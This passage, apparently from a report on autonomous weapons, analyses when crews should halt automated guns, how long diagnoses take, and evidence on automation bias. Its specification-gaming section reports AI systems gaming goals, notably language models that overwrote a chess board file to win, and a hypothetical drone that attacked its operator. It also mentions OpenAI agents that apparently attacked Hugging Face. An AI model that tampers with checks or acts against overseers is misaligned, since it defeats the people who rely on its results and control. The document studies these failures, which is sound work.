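The top row might describe a quiet afternoon at the base, with farmers in the fields and no reported attack. The crew's initial 10% estimate already exceeds the threshold, so the crew should stop the guns at the first surprise, before checking the camera or radar to diagnose it. In the bottom row, the base may be under heavy attack with hundreds of people in the open, and the crew should let the guns fire even when the evidence makes error more likely than not. The better sign leads to a different decision from the weaker one only when the losses are equal.

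The table covers cases in which the sign has appeared, but its absence is also informative. If the second radar shows an object, the probability of error falls from 10% to about 4.5%. That is below the 9% threshold, so on the quiet afternoon a crew that could check the radar instantly would have a reason to let the guns continue. The check can change the decision here because 10% is just above the threshold. If a wrong engagement were thirty times as bad as a mistaken halt, the threshold would be about 3%, and the crew should stop the guns regardless of what the radar showed.

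Both losses depend partly on how and where the weapon is used. Scharre's term *damage potential* means the harm a failing system can do before someone corrects it. It depends on the kind of weapon and its surroundings, how fast it engages, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach and how long the correction takes. A battery with 2,000 rounds beside a village has a larger $C_w$ than one with 20 rounds in a desert. The loss from stopping is smaller if the crew can hold fire for a few seconds and then resume. If a full halt causes a loss equal to $C_w$ and a pause causes a tenth of that, the threshold falls from 50% for halting to 9% for pausing.

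The rule also measures a dead farmer and a destroyed hangar on the same scale, which many people would refuse to do. As Amoroso and colleagues summarise it, the law of war allows attacks to be directed only at combatants, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A commander cannot get round these limits by choosing a large enough $C_s$. But people can use the calculation to work out before a battle, when there is time to argue, how sure a crew should be before it stops the guns.

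### Move 37 and move 79

The board game Go has produced some of the best-documented examples of good and bad surprises. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first took AlphaGo's 37th move in game two for a mistake. Quartz's *It's not a human move*, published during the match, reports that some observers thought it must be a glitch.

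The rest of the game showed that Move 37 was a useful new tactic, so there was no need to suppose a hidden fault. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it, and AlphaGo won. The program could arrive at such a move because its search starts from human-like preferences but can override them when other moves lead to better outcomes, according to an interview published by the University of Toronto.

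Google put the chance that a human would play AlphaGo's move 37 at 1 in 10,000. It gave the same figure for Lee Sedol's move 78 in game four, which won him the game. These figures measure how surprising a move is, not how good it is. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that the professional player Michael Redmond reviewed game four and became convinced that Lee's move did not actually work. It succeeded because AlphaGo answered it badly.

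AlphaGo's answer, move 79, was a real mistake. AlphaGo contains a network that estimates its chance of winning from any position. According to NPR (2016), Hassabis said this estimate was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" at move 87. Someone who used this estimate as an alarm would have had no clear warning until eight moves after the error. Inverse reported that Hassabis said after the game, "We're not sure what happened yet". His team was still trying to understand the mistake the next day, Garlock writes.

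*AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), DeepMind's match log, leaves open whether one of AlphaGo's early moves in game five was an error or an inventive idea that worked. AlphaGo won the game, but a player can win despite a bad move, so the result did not settle the question.

Telling adaptation from malfunction is much easier in Go than at an air base. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and nobody is jamming the sensors. AlphaGo's engineers could also consult its internal estimates and replay any position, but they still needed more than a day to explain move 79, while the gun crew has a few seconds and less information.

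### Head-on attacks in AlphaDogfight

Observers of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air-combat contest, could clearly see what the winning software was doing, but they disagreed about whether it was a good idea.

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Eight teams entered software that flew simulated F-16 fighters in close combat. Software from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the final in August 2020 and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot (call sign "Banger") 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

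Heron's software would turn straight towards its opponent, fire its gun and veer away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2020), US pilots in training must normally stay 500 feet apart and may not face each other directly. The distance prevents accidents, and it is also useful in combat because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

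Reactions at the time were mixed. The Center for Public Integrity took the tactic as a sign that computers can find novel solutions and that people must monitor them for unintended consequences. Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* reports that pilots at the event quickly pointed out that the tactic broke training rules. According to Aviation Today (2020), an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the broadcast called the software's aim "superhuman" but cautioned that the simulation was far from real F-16 combat training.

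Ben Bell, Heron's senior machine learning engineer, told Sandboxx News that the software gave equal weight to damaging the opponent and to limiting its own risk, and that it would attack head-on if it estimated a 51% chance of a kill. This follows from the same arithmetic as the stopping threshold. Suppose a head-on pass always ends with one of the two aircraft shot down. If losing your own aircraft counts as much as destroying the enemy's, attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a kill is above 50%. If your own loss counts twice as much, perhaps because a person is aboard, the threshold rises to 67% and the software should turn away at 51%.

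So the same manoeuvre can be a useful tactic when it is flown by a cheap drone that commanders are willing to lose, but the result of a badly specified goal when it is flown by an aircraft with a pilot. Nobody can tell which it is from a recording of the fight alone, because the answer depends on what the commanders wanted. Bell said that Heron could adjust the software to put more weight on its own safety. He also thought that a tactic could be effective even if it scared human pilots. That is true, but a pilot flying alongside might reasonably want to know how much risk the tactic involved.

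The contest did show that the tactic won in the simulator. By the Center for Public Integrity's count, Heron's software shot down other teams' aircraft 213 times and lost 16 of its own. But the organisers, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), acknowledge in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that the top teams' software had "perfect state information", which they call unrealistic. It always had exact data on where both aircraft were and what they were doing. Heron's attack depended on keeping the opponent inside a cone of one degree, so a sensor error of a degree or two might turn a winning pass into a collision.

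Testing has since moved to real aircraft. GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone* (2024) reports that in 2023 an AI-controlled F-16 with people on board flew a practice dogfight against a human pilot. DARPA plans to extend flight tests to several aircraft at once. Such tests can show whether a tactic depends on perfect information, but someone still has to decide beforehand how much risk a commander should accept and write that into the system's goal.

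### Documented specification gaming

*Specification gaming*, which includes the reward hacking described earlier, is behaviour that satisfies the literal goal while defeating its purpose. A simulated dogfight gives a true score only at the end, so developers often add rewards along the way for behaviour that experts consider good. These extra rewards can lead to specification gaming. DeMay and colleagues warn that they are "prone to incentivizing behaviors that are often unintended". Their own software instead learned from versions of the fight that started easy and gradually became harder, and from many games against earlier copies of itself.

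*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known example from a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. The researchers wanted the software to finish the race quickly, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The software found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored about 20% more than human players on average. The boat's movements looked like a fault and the score looked like a success, so an observer needed both to see that the software had learned to collect points instead of finishing the race.

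In a more recent case, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told language models to win at chess against a strong chess program (*Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, 2025). The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game, and some of them tampered with the game instead of playing it out. In one run, a model overwrote the file that held the board position, giving itself a winning position, and its opponent resigned. The final result looked like a remarkable win, but the record of the model's commands showed the tampering.

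These cases come from a video game and a test environment, so they do not show how often a weapon would behave this way. But the behaviour can succeed by the measure its developers chose, which makes it easy to mistake for a new tactic. People could easily identify it once they had the score, the recording and time to compare them. A gun crew usually sees only the behaviour, not how it scores on the developers' measure.

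The most famous military example is hypothetical. On 1 June 2023 the *Guardian* reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had described a drone that earned points for destroying air defences and attacked the operator who stopped it from doing so. When told not to kill the operator, it destroyed the control tower. The next day the Air Force said it had run no such simulation, and Hamilton said he had meant a thought experiment, though he considered the outcome plausible.

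Wood's discussion of the imagined drone is still useful because he applies two tests of military skill proposed by Andrew Hill and Gregg Thompson of the US Army War College. They suggested that an advanced autonomous weapon should be able to invent new ways of fighting when its situation is unfavourable, and should sometimes depart from its orders to serve a larger aim. Wood notes that a drone that gets round its operator has taken a step towards both abilities, but he also calls this a clear failure. Developers who reward inventiveness will need some other way to tell the inventions they want from the ones they don't, and Wood expects them to do this mostly through testing.

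### Why a good record makes errors harder to suspect

AlphaGo's mistake in game four was harder to recognise because its earlier surprises had turned out well. Commentators had wondered throughout the match whether its odd moves were errors, but most were only unusual, according to Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer* (2016). By game four, an observer had good reason to give another odd move the benefit of the doubt. This is one match, not a controlled experiment, but Bayes' rule also implies that when odd moves keep turning out well, an observer should think the next one less likely to be an error.

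Suppose engineers improve the guns until only 1% of surprising engagements are wrong, instead of 10%. The second radar is as good as before and again shows nothing at the aim point. Out of 1,000 surprising engagements, 10 are now wrong and 990 are right. This sign appears in 6 of the wrong ones and about 50 of the right ones, so when it appears, the probability of error is only 11%. With equal losses, the crew should let the guns fire despite a sign that would earlier have been enough to stop them. The crew would need a second, independent sign of the same strength to push the probability above 50%.

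The crew is right to be slower to halt the new guns, and the base is safer overall. With the old guns, a crew that halted whenever the second radar showed nothing would have stopped 60 of the 100 wrong engagements and let 40 through. With the new guns, the crew stops none on that sign alone, but only 10 happen. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a separate problem that can make a crew slower than the evidence justifies.

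The crew is wrong to be patient with the weapon if its record makes it look more reliable than it is. Wood warns that if the public treats every test failure as a scandal, developers will have a reason to hide failures, and they will seem to make fewer errors without building safer weapons.

Even an honestly kept record applies only to the conditions in which it was made. Suppose the army moves the improved guns to a new sector, where farm drones are common and the trees have a different radar signature. In this sector 40% of surprising engagements are wrong, but the crew still relies on the old figure of 1%. When the second radar shows nothing, the crew puts the probability of error at 11%, when it is actually 89%, and lets the guns fire. Out of 1,000 surprising engagements, 400 are now wrong. The crew lets all 400 proceed, although the second radar shows nothing in 240 of them, which is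 good reason to stop those.

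## How much time there is, and how much a diagnosis takes

A crew can know exactly how sure it must be before stopping a weapon and still stop it too late. Whether it acts in time depends on the halt time, counted from the first wrong engagement, and on how soon the weapon next does something irreversible. For a gun, the deadline is the next shot, and for a missile with a working abort function, it is the last moment when an abort would still divert the missile.

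### What halt time consists of

Suppose the battery at the air base launches a small missile at a farmer's crop-spraying drone and has more missiles ready. Somebody first has to notice that something odd has happened, which might take 4 seconds if an operator is watching the camera feed. The crew then spends 12 seconds comparing the camera with the second radar and concludes that the software has probably mistaken something harmless for a threat. Deciding to stop, perhaps after a word with an officer, takes another 4 seconds. The order reaches the launcher over a cable in 1 second, and the launcher needs 4 more to abandon the launch it has begun. The halt time is the sum:

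$$T = T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{understand}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{transmit}} + T_{\text{effect}} = 4 + 12 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 25 \text{ seconds}$$

The numbers are invented, but some parts of a real halt time would be much easier to predict than others. Engineers can time the cable and the launcher on a test range, and both should perform much the same in battle unless jamming or damage cuts the link. The crew may notice an error within seconds or may never notice it, for example if they make the same mistake as the weapon, as they did with the friendly reconnaissance drone.

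Understanding a surprise can take anywhere from seconds to hours, but it is the only step a crew can skip. On a quiet afternoon with farmers in the fields, the crew should skip it and halt the battery at the first surprise. This takes 13 seconds instead of 25.

### From seconds to wrong engagements

Let *M* be the number of missiles in the magazine and *t* the interval between launches. If the weapon keeps repeating its mistake, the number of wrong engagements before the stop takes effect is

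$$N = \min\left(M,\; 1 + \left\lfloor \frac{T}{t} \right\rfloor\right)$$

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and the 1 counts the first wrong engagement, at 0 seconds. With 16 missiles and a launch every 10 seconds, a halt after 25 seconds allows 3 wrong engagements, at 0, 10 and 20 seconds. A crew that skips the diagnosis and halts after 13 seconds allows 2. If the diagnosis takes 287 seconds instead of 12, the halt comes after 300 seconds. The battery could have launched 31 missiles by then, but it has only 16, so it launches all of them.

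The last missile leaves 150 seconds after the first, so a halt after that prevents nothing. Cutting the halt time from 300 to 200 seconds therefore makes no difference, but cutting it from 140 to 40 seconds reduces the wrong engagements from 15 to 5. To keep them to *n*, the crew needs a halt time shorter than *n* times *t*. To keep them to one, it would have to halt in less than 10 seconds, which this crew cannot do even if it skips the diagnosis.

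If designers made the battery wait 30 seconds between launches, a halt that takes 25 seconds would come in time to prevent a second wrong engagement, but the battery would let most of a drone swarm through. Defence against missiles allows even less time. A missile flying at 300 metres per second that comes over the horizon 15 kilometres away arrives 50 seconds later. A crew that holds fire for 25 seconds to investigate a surprise uses up half its warning time and gives up two or three launches.

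The formula treats every engagement after the first as wrong, as if every target were a farm drone. If only one in five of the later engagements is wrong and the battery empties its magazine, the expected number of wrong engagements is 1 + 15 × 0.2, or 4. This is a better result, but the crew would see about a dozen correct hits among the wrong ones and would probably take longer to notice the problem.

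### Damage potential

Scharre uses damage potential to compare weapons. He starts from the *inherent hazard*, which depends on the weapon's task and where it operates. A weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one armed with a taser, and a weapon that attacks people endangers civilians more than one that attacks only tanks or radars. The formula above then shows how often the weapon can repeat a mistake. Reach matters because a weapon that covers more ground comes across more things it could mistake for a target.

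Scharre then adds up the damage potential of all weapons of one type operating at the same time, because a software flaw in one probably exists in the rest. If 20 batteries shared the flaw and all encountered farm drones on the same day, 25-second halts would allow 60 wrong engagements and 300-second halts would allow 320. That is a worst case, since most batteries might never encounter a farm drone.

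His comparison of two anti-radar weapons separates the effect of time and reach from that of the warhead. A crew launches the HARM, a high-speed missile, at a radar whose position it knows or strongly suspects. The missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its seeker covers only a small area. The Harpy, a loitering munition, circles over an area until it finds a radar and then dives into it. It can stay up for more than two and a half hours, over thirty times as long as the HARM, and its operators need only a general idea of where enemy radars might be.

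Scharre asks what would happen if the HARM and the Harpy had the same fault and mistook friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM would hit such an object only if it happened to be in the seeker's view during the short time the seeker was on, whereas the Harpy would have hours to find one over a wide area.

Both weapons destroy themselves on their first target, so *M* is 1 and a mistake can recur only if the operator launches more of them. Suppose an operator launches one weapon every ten minutes and each strikes at the end of its flight. With HARMs, the operator can see the first wrong hit before launching a second missile. With Harpies, the first wrong hit comes after two and a half hours, when 14 more are already in the air. Scharre warns that recalling them may be impossible. Even if the operator stops launching at once, the last of the 14 launched could keep searching for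 more than two hours.

Scharre describes a hypothetical reusable drone with the same seeker and several missiles, which could search for targets as freely as the Harpy and attack more of them. If a person had to approve each target, a fault would do about as much damage as with the HARM, because the person could refuse the next target after one bad result. Without that approval, the drone could keep attacking the wrong objects until it ran out of missiles, and it might stay airborne for 8 to 24 hours.

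A weapon that can do more damage may still be the better choice if it fails less often. Scharre accepts this and counts both the probability and the consequences of failure as risk. Suppose a weapon that needs human approval goes wrong on one mission in 1,000, and its operator always stops it after one wrong engagement. It then averages 1 wrong engagement per 1,000 missions. An autonomous weapon that goes wrong on only one mission in 10,000 averages 1.6 if it fires all 16 missiles each time, but 0.3 if its crew halts it after 3. At one launch every 10 seconds, the autonomous weapon is safer on average as long as its crew can halt it within 90 seconds.

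An average is also the same whether 16 wrong engagements happen in three minutes or over several years. Commanders may reasonably consider the three-minute case worse, especially if it could start a war.

### How long people have taken

The table lists recorded times and, for each, the number of wrong engagements the example battery would make if halting it took that long. None of the cases involves an operator halting a machine-learned weapon, so the last column gives only a sense of scale.

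| What people did | Time | Wrong engagements by the battery |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers took back control of an automated car after an alert (average of study means) | 2.72 seconds | 1 |
| Pilots of Air France 447 recognised that they had lost their airspeed readings | 11 seconds | 2 |
| The slowest driver in a study of non-urgent takeovers took back control | 25.7 seconds | 3 |
| Boat crews rescued a captain after a drone boat capsized his tug | About 3 minutes | 16 |
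| Operators at Three Mile Island found a closed valve | 8 minutes | 16 |
| Astronauts and ground control found the source of Apollo 13's odd readings | 17 minutes | 16 |
| Operators at Three Mile Island found a valve stuck open | 2 hours 20 minutes | 16 |
| OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 7 days after the attack ended | 16 |
| The public learned what investigators had found in the wreckage of Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia | 49 days after the strike | 16 |

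#### Drivers of automated cars

Researchers have timed drivers far more often than weapon crews. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. Mean times in that analysis ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). The 2025 paper itself measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, such as a small turn of the wheel or more than 10% pressure on the brake pedal. It also cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

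For a gun crew, these times are closer to a minimum than an estimate. In the typical experiment, the car alerts the driver that it has reached its limits. A classifier that labels a crop-sprayer "attack drone, 0.98" raises no such alert, so the gun crew has to notice the problem unaided. The driver also doesn't need to know why the car reached its limits, because braking is usually sensible whatever the cause.

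Averages also hide how long the slowest people take. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers who were in no hurry took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, with a long tail of slow responses. A design based on the average would not give the slowest drivers enough time. In slides in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) caution that individual drivers in their own meta-analysis could have taken much longer than the means. They add that participants knew they were in an experiment, and that the analysis covered how fast drivers took over but not how well they then drove.

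Some of the factors that help drivers take over faster from automated driving might also help a weapon's crew. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* reports shorter mean times when the situation was urgent, when the alert was a sound or a vibration, when drivers had no handheld device, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. A crew that has practised halting the battery and hears an alarm when the radars disagree should therefore react sooner than a crew with neither the practice nor the alarm, though not necessarily correctly.

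More warning gives people more time, but they also respond later. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) reports that, in earlier meta-analyses, each extra second of warning generally delayed drivers' responses by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. Ten extra seconds of warning would leave a driver with about seven or eight more seconds after responding. Liang and colleagues add that very short warnings can make drivers overreact, while very long ones add little safety and may lead drivers to dismiss the takeover request as a false alarm.

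#### Air France 447 and Three Mile Island

In an unfamiliar emergency, people may find one fault quickly and still misunderstand what the whole system is doing. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disengaged. Scharre recounts that the pilots correctly identified the loss of airspeed readings eleven seconds later, when the aircraft was flying normally, at a proper speed and full altitude. The pilots then made a series of errors that stalled it, misread what it was doing throughout, and discovered their mistake too late to recover. All 228 people on board died.

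The pilots diagnosed the sensors in eleven seconds, a speed that would help a gun crew. But they next needed to understand how the aircraft was responding to their own inputs. Scharre partly blames poor displays and automation that was opaque to the pilots even though it followed written rules.

On 28 March 1979, a small leak at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led to the loss of the pumps that cooled the reactor. Within 13 seconds, several automatic safety systems and the operators had responded, but none had dealt with the two valves that mattered. One, in the emergency cooling system, was closed when it should have been open, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. The operators found it after eight minutes. The other, a pressure-relief valve, had opened as designed and then stuck open, and its indicator light had also failed. The operators took two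 hours and 20 minutes to find that fault, while water escaped from the core and they took some steps that turned out to be wrong.

The automatic shutdown had already stopped the nuclear reaction, but the core still produced heat and needed water. A weapon's crew faces a similar problem if it halts the launcher but missiles already in the air keep flying. Stopping also helps less if nobody knows what else is wrong.

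The Apollo 13 astronauts had an advantage over most remote operators because they were inside the spacecraft. They heard a bang and felt a jolt when an oxygen tank exploded. They and ground control still needed 17 minutes to trace the strange instrument readings to their source.

Scharre draws on Charles Perrow's theory that such accidents are "normal" in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly, and he stresses that these organisations were neither sloppy nor lazy. His cases overrepresent slow diagnoses because they became famous for going badly, while the many faults that pilots and plant operators identify within a minute get little attention. The cases still show that trained people with good instruments can need minutes or hours to diagnose a fault, and the example battery is empty after two and a half minutes.

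#### The drone boat and the tug

The closest of these cases to an autonomous weapon involved one of several unarmed drone boats that the US Navy was testing in a California harbour on 23 June 2025. The drone boat capsized the support boat that was towing it. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026) reproduces an account of the accident from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The drone boat's autonomy software was supposed to stay off until the boats were well out to sea. It came on in the harbour, with an instruction to keep 80 metres away from every other object, while the drone boat was still tied to the support boat.

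The drone boat sped off, swung back and forth in front of the tug and overturned it, throwing the captain into the water. He had no way to take control. The drone then turned and sped towards him, for reasons Manson calls unclear. Another captain drove his boat between them, and a third boat pulled the man out. By then, three minutes had passed since the trouble began.

The three minutes therefore run until the rescue, and the account does not give the time when anyone stopped the drone. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an advocacy piece, loosely describes the three minutes as the time the drone spent outside human control. The rescuers did not know why the drone was behaving as it did, but they could act because they saw a man in its path and had a boat to put in the way.

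The diagnosis came afterwards, and published accounts of it still differ. According to Manson, a safety investigation soon found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on the autonomy mode. A Navy spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* said only that the craft had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". A Reuters report, published in Dawn as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), cites an unnamed person who blamed both software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boat's own systems and the added autonomy software. Manson reports that the engineers' remedies included a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of the boat's current mode. The display would help the next crew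 diagnose such a problem faster, because they could see at a glance that autonomy was on.

A few weeks later, another drone boat stopped unexpectedly during a Navy test. According to The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California*, operators were trying to diagnose a software problem when a second drone boat ran into the stopped boat and rode over its foredeck. The operators may have been making progress, but they had not finished the diagnosis before the collision.

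### Two slow diagnoses from 2026

An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The agents were software, not weapons, but the case shows that an operator may need days to learn that its own system is responsible. Until then, it has no reason to start asking why the system misbehaved.

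The other case involves a weapon that probably used a learned model to choose its target. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone hit a wall near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded. Early reports gave two deaths, and the toll later rose to three, according to Outlook India. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a *New York Times* report, describes the findings of Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage of this drone and others found in the city. They concluded that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, where it chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, by itself.

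Air-defence commanders first suspected this because the drones carried small Nvidia computers and had no antennas. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same report, adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six and that none was transmitting radio signals. The experts then opened the computer's files. They found pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course, and code that they say showed which kinds of objects it had learned to recognise and attack.

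The findings became public on 24 August, 49 days after the strike. The investigators may have finished much sooner, since Kramer gives no date for their conclusion. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Meduza notes that similar wreckage had turned up before 6 July, so the investigators also had a head start. The evidence is fairly strong for a battlefield case, but it comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not confirmed it. The *Times* photographed computers in two other recovered drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in its report.

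Even a complete account of how the drone worked would not establish whether this was a wrong engagement, meaning one its operators did not intend. Local officials say Russia had been aiming these drones at pumps and propane tanks at gas stations. If so, the software may have picked the kind of object its operators wanted, and the drone may have hit the wall because its steering failed. An engineer looking for a fault in the target recognition might then find none.

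Nobody could have halted the drone after launch, because it had no antenna to receive a radio order. Each drone carried one warhead, so the operators could limit a repeated error only by stopping launches, and they were sending the drones in waves. Without antennas, the drones also could not send back pictures of the targets they had selected. The Ukrainian investigators, who had some of the unexploded drones and could read an unencrypted computer, may have learned more about some of those selections than the people who launched the drones.

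## How well people supervise automated decisions

The gun crew at the air base has little to do on most days except watch for the rare wrong engagement. Researchers have given students, pilots and military cadets comparable jobs in simulators and surveys. The machines in these experiments were simpler than a weapon that uses machine learning, and most only gave advice.

### Watching for rare failures

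People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, an effect called the *vigilance decrement*. In a simulated 40-minute drive in a partly automated car, people noticed fewer hazards as the drive went on. They also reported that monitoring the car was demanding and stressful.

People can become worse at noticing an automated system's failures when its reliability is constant. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed this in 1993 by having people watch for failures in an automated system while doing other tasks. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting failures. When watching the system was their only task, people detected failures very well in both conditions. It seems that people were able to detect the failures but shifted their attention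 to the other tasks when monitoring appeared unnecessary.

The crew may also get no sign that the guns have become less reliable. In a human factors paper, Tan and colleagues call this silent reliability degradation. Operators have to infer the change from a few scattered errors while they keep working. A classifier would degrade in this way if a new kind of farm drone appeared, since the labels and scores would look the same as before.

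A person who only watches a machine can lose track of what it is doing, even when it works as designed. Airline pilots have this problem with flight computers, which can steer an aircraft in many modes and switch between some of them without a command. An *automation surprise* occurs when the computer behaves differently from what the crew expects. Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent*, ran full simulated flights of the Airbus A-320, one of the most advanced automated airliners, and found that pilots still had automation surprises and lost track of the active mode. In earlier simulator tests, twenty experienced pilots could operate a flight computer in standard situations but had gaps in their understanding that could cause problems in unusual, urgent ones.

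Engineers wrote the rules these flight computers followed, and the cockpit displays usually showed the data that would have explained the surprise, but the pilots had to find it on several screens and put it together in time. A crew using a learned classifier would have to do the same without any written rules to look up.

Long periods of watching may also weaken the judgement a crew needs to step in. Inside Science describes a study by Casner and colleagues of pilots who normally fly with automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control held up reasonably well, but the researchers concluded that the thinking skills needed for manual flying may depend on how actively pilots stay engaged while supervising. A gun crew might similarly remember how to halt the guns but be out of practice at telling a drone from a bird.

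### Missed events and wrong prompts

Automation bias, which is too much trust in a machine, can cause two kinds of error. A person makes an error of *omission* when they fail to act because the machine gave no prompt. They make an error of *commission* when they follow a wrong prompt without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without a computer aid. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They kept an aircraft on course with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an aid that announced the events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

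*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) compares students who worked with and without an automated aid. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

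They still did better overall. The averages in the table are from Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on this research. The "about 6" follows from the totals.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | About 6 |
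| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the other 12, so it helped overall if all mistakes counted equally. If a mistake on one of those 12 events had been twice as serious as a mistake on an ordinary event, the students would have been better off without the aid.

On average, the students believed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so a belief that it was nearly perfect does not explain why they followed it. But those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

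Professional pilots made errors of commission too. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the cockpit computer gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, and later said on a questionnaire that the computer's message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of highly automated aircraft and found that the pilots, when describing their decisions, were likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. After a wrong engagement, a gun crew could make the same honest mistake and report having seen a drone on the camera feed that was not there, so investigators would need the recording.

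A crew that lets the automated guns it supervises keep firing at a crop-sprayer makes something like two errors at once, accepting a wrong label and failing to act when nothing has prompted it to. An experiment on whether people follow wrong advice tests only the first error.

### Advice on whether an aircraft is hostile

The largest experiment on a military task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested whether people follow advice. It surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds each. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then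 change it. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and practical experience into one index. With other factors held constant, people at the bottom of the index changed their answers 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those at the top 16%. They compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

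Half of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The top of the curve also describes few people, since only 25 participants correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI. The survey compared different people, so it can't show that teaching someone about AI would move them along the curve.

People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. People changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This is weak evidence about time pressure, because the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last.

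In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were at most 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8% of the time (95% confidence interval 4% to 12%), compared with 18% for the civilians (15% to 21%). Both estimates adjust for practice scores, attitudes to AI and several other differences.

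The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested as when it described the adviser as still in testing. The adviser's testing status made almost no difference to the civilians. The cadets' result is encouraging for gun crews if the test record they rely on fits the conditions they are fighting in.

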